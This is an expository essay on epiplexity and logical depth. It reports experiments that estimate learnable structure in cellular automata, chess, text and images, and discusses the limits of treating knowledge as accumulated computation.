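Epiplexity and logical depth don't always agree. Depth measures how long it takes to produce an object from a short description, while epiplexity measures how many bits of program are useful to an observer. The second million digits of π may be deep, but their epiplexity is low for every observer. An observer with enough time can compute them with a short program, and one without enough time can't distinguish them from random digits.

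### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate uses the loss curve, which records how well a network predicts each batch of data before training on it. They add up the difference between the loss at each point and the final network's loss:

S ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss at the time − loss of the final network)

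On a graph, the estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays at 2, the estimate is a million bits. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

This estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result needn't be a limit on anything. It also relies on an argument that the final network has a short description, but that argument doesn't guarantee that anyone could decode the description within the time allowed.

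A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher. It counts the bits needed to identify the text the teacher generated, given the student's predictions. This provides an actual code for the student's weights, but takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger. Both methods mostly rank datasets in the same order of structure, especially datasets of the same kind, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the numbers.

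### What the experiments found

Some of the experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of examples for each of three rules. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the model learned almost immediately. The loss never improved under rule 30 but kept falling slowly under rule 54, the only one of the three that gave high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are nearly the same length and take the same time to run, so neither length nor running time predicts how much there is to learn from the output.

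Another experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows first, much like a chain of thought. With limited computing, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it apparently learned how larger patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to this model having learned to apply the rule itself repeatedly, which takes a shorter program. An observer with less time to compute needs to know more, as Achille and Soatto's argument about savants would also predict. Finzi and colleagues consider such drops unusual, and expect that more computing will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

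A model may also have to learn something that the program generating its data never used. In one test, the researchers hid some of the starting cells of a 32-cell row and had a model predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The program only has to run the rule forwards, but the model has to work out what the hidden cells could have been. The computing needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and hiding a few cells raised epiplexity.

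For chess, the researchers trained models on a large collection of online games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but going the other way means reconstructing how the game might have gone. The position-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except with very little compute. After further training, models that had learned from it did about as well as the others at choosing the best move in chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. These results cover only two tasks, and the researchers stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, regardless of whether that structure will be useful.

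They also compared text from the Web, chess games and small photographs, using models of up to 160 million parameters and about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, which may help explain why training on text prepares a model for so many other tasks. Photographs had the least, although they contained the most information in total. More than 99% of that information was random to these models, largely the exact values of pixels. Even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information.

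### Facts that computation can't supply

These theories work best when the solver already has everything that determines the answer. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, and the axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are right. Reasoning alone cannot recover a stranger's telephone number or the founding year of a small museum, because somebody had to observe or decide those facts.

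A defender could reply that knowing a seven-digit telephone number saves about 23 bits of search, since anyone can find it by dialling all ten million possibilities. But the people who answer the telephone supply the information in that search. Achille and Soatto can treat learning purely as a way to save time because they assume a checker that already contains whatever information the solver lacks. They acknowledge that most real problems also require learning from data what the checker would have provided.

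The difficulty appears in Achille and Soatto's own example of data that obey Hilberg's law, an endless supply of yes-or-no facts, each fixed at random before any text exists, with some mentioned much more often than others. A learner can't derive any of these facts and has to remember each one when it comes up. They suggest that the facts could stand for theorems or subroutines that a reasoner calls by name. That is a reasonable analogy for how the facts speed up later work, but a reasoner can recover a forgotten theorem by proving it again, which is impossible for these random facts.

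The claim that knowledge is accumulated computation describes mathematics and games well, but it is too broad. A language model's weights must hold both knowledge that fits this description and knowledge that doesn't. Ruis and colleagues found a similar division when they studied which training documents influenced a model's responses. Documents that influenced factual responses often contained the answers, while those that influenced mathematical responses often contained methods.

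### Work that isn't worth keeping

Computation isn't enough for knowledge either. A computer that counts to a trillion does a lot of work but can discard all of it except, perhaps, the fact that it finished. Rule 30 takes as many steps as rule 54 but leaves nothing for the model to learn. Logical depth excludes the counting, because a short program can print the final number at once, but it still rates some useless objects as deep. Bennett describes one that is deep by construction, the first string of a given length that fast programs are very unlikely to produce. Finding it would take an impractically long time, and there is no reason to think it would be useful to anyone who had it.

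A result is worth storing if it saves time on questions that come up often enough to justify the storage it takes up. The times table easily meets this standard. A table of all ten-digit sums would save only a few steps on each sum and would be too large to build. By this standard, usefulness depends on the questions people ask as much as on the work done to produce the result, so neither depth nor epiplexity can measure it alone.

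### Answers without reasons

Philosophers usually hold that someone who can quickly give a correct answer knows it only if they also have some justification for it. A printed table of logarithms contains a great deal of finished computation, but someone who uses a table with a misprint can't notice the error unless they can recompute or check the entry. Aaronson's condition for a known prime includes a proof that the number is prime, as well as a fast way to write it down.

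Training on rewards often stores the answer without the reason, because a wrong method can end up in the weights if it works for most training problems. The two-column shortcut for addition is accumulated computation, and it is much faster than searching through totals, but a model that used it wouldn't know how to add.

The objection is less serious where answers are easy to check. A model that recalls a factorisation can multiply the factors together, and one that recalls a theorem may be able to write a proof that Lean accepts. In such cases, finding the answer took most of the computation, and the model can reconstruct the justification when asked. To justify a date or a name, it would need a source, and the weights seldom record where a fact came from. We still say that people know when the Second World War ended even if they can't remember where they learned it, but they can usually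 tell us whether they are sure, and roughly why.

### Quantities that nobody can calculate

No program can calculate logical depth exactly in general, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that takes a very long time to finish. Shared information can't be calculated exactly either if we define it through shortest descriptions. Bennett notes that depth also varies somewhat with the choice of computer, and is only robust for objects of more than a few thousand bits.

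The versions that researchers can calculate depend on a particular model or family of models. An estimate of epiplexity measures what one kind of network, with certain training settings, extracted from the data, and a better network might find structure where this one found noise. Finzi and colleagues tune the settings carefully to reduce this problem, but cannot remove it. The proof that highly structured data exist is also weak, since it shows only that epiplexity can grow like the logarithm of the data's length, far more slowly than it seems to grow in practice.

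Achille and Soatto's speed-up is easier to measure, because it requires only the probability a model gives a solution before and after training. If a model gave the correct answer to a ten-digit sum a probability of one in a billion before training and nearly one afterwards, training saved about 30 bits of search. The figure would be the same whether the model had stored that sum or learned to add, so a researcher would have to use sums absent from training to tell the two apart.
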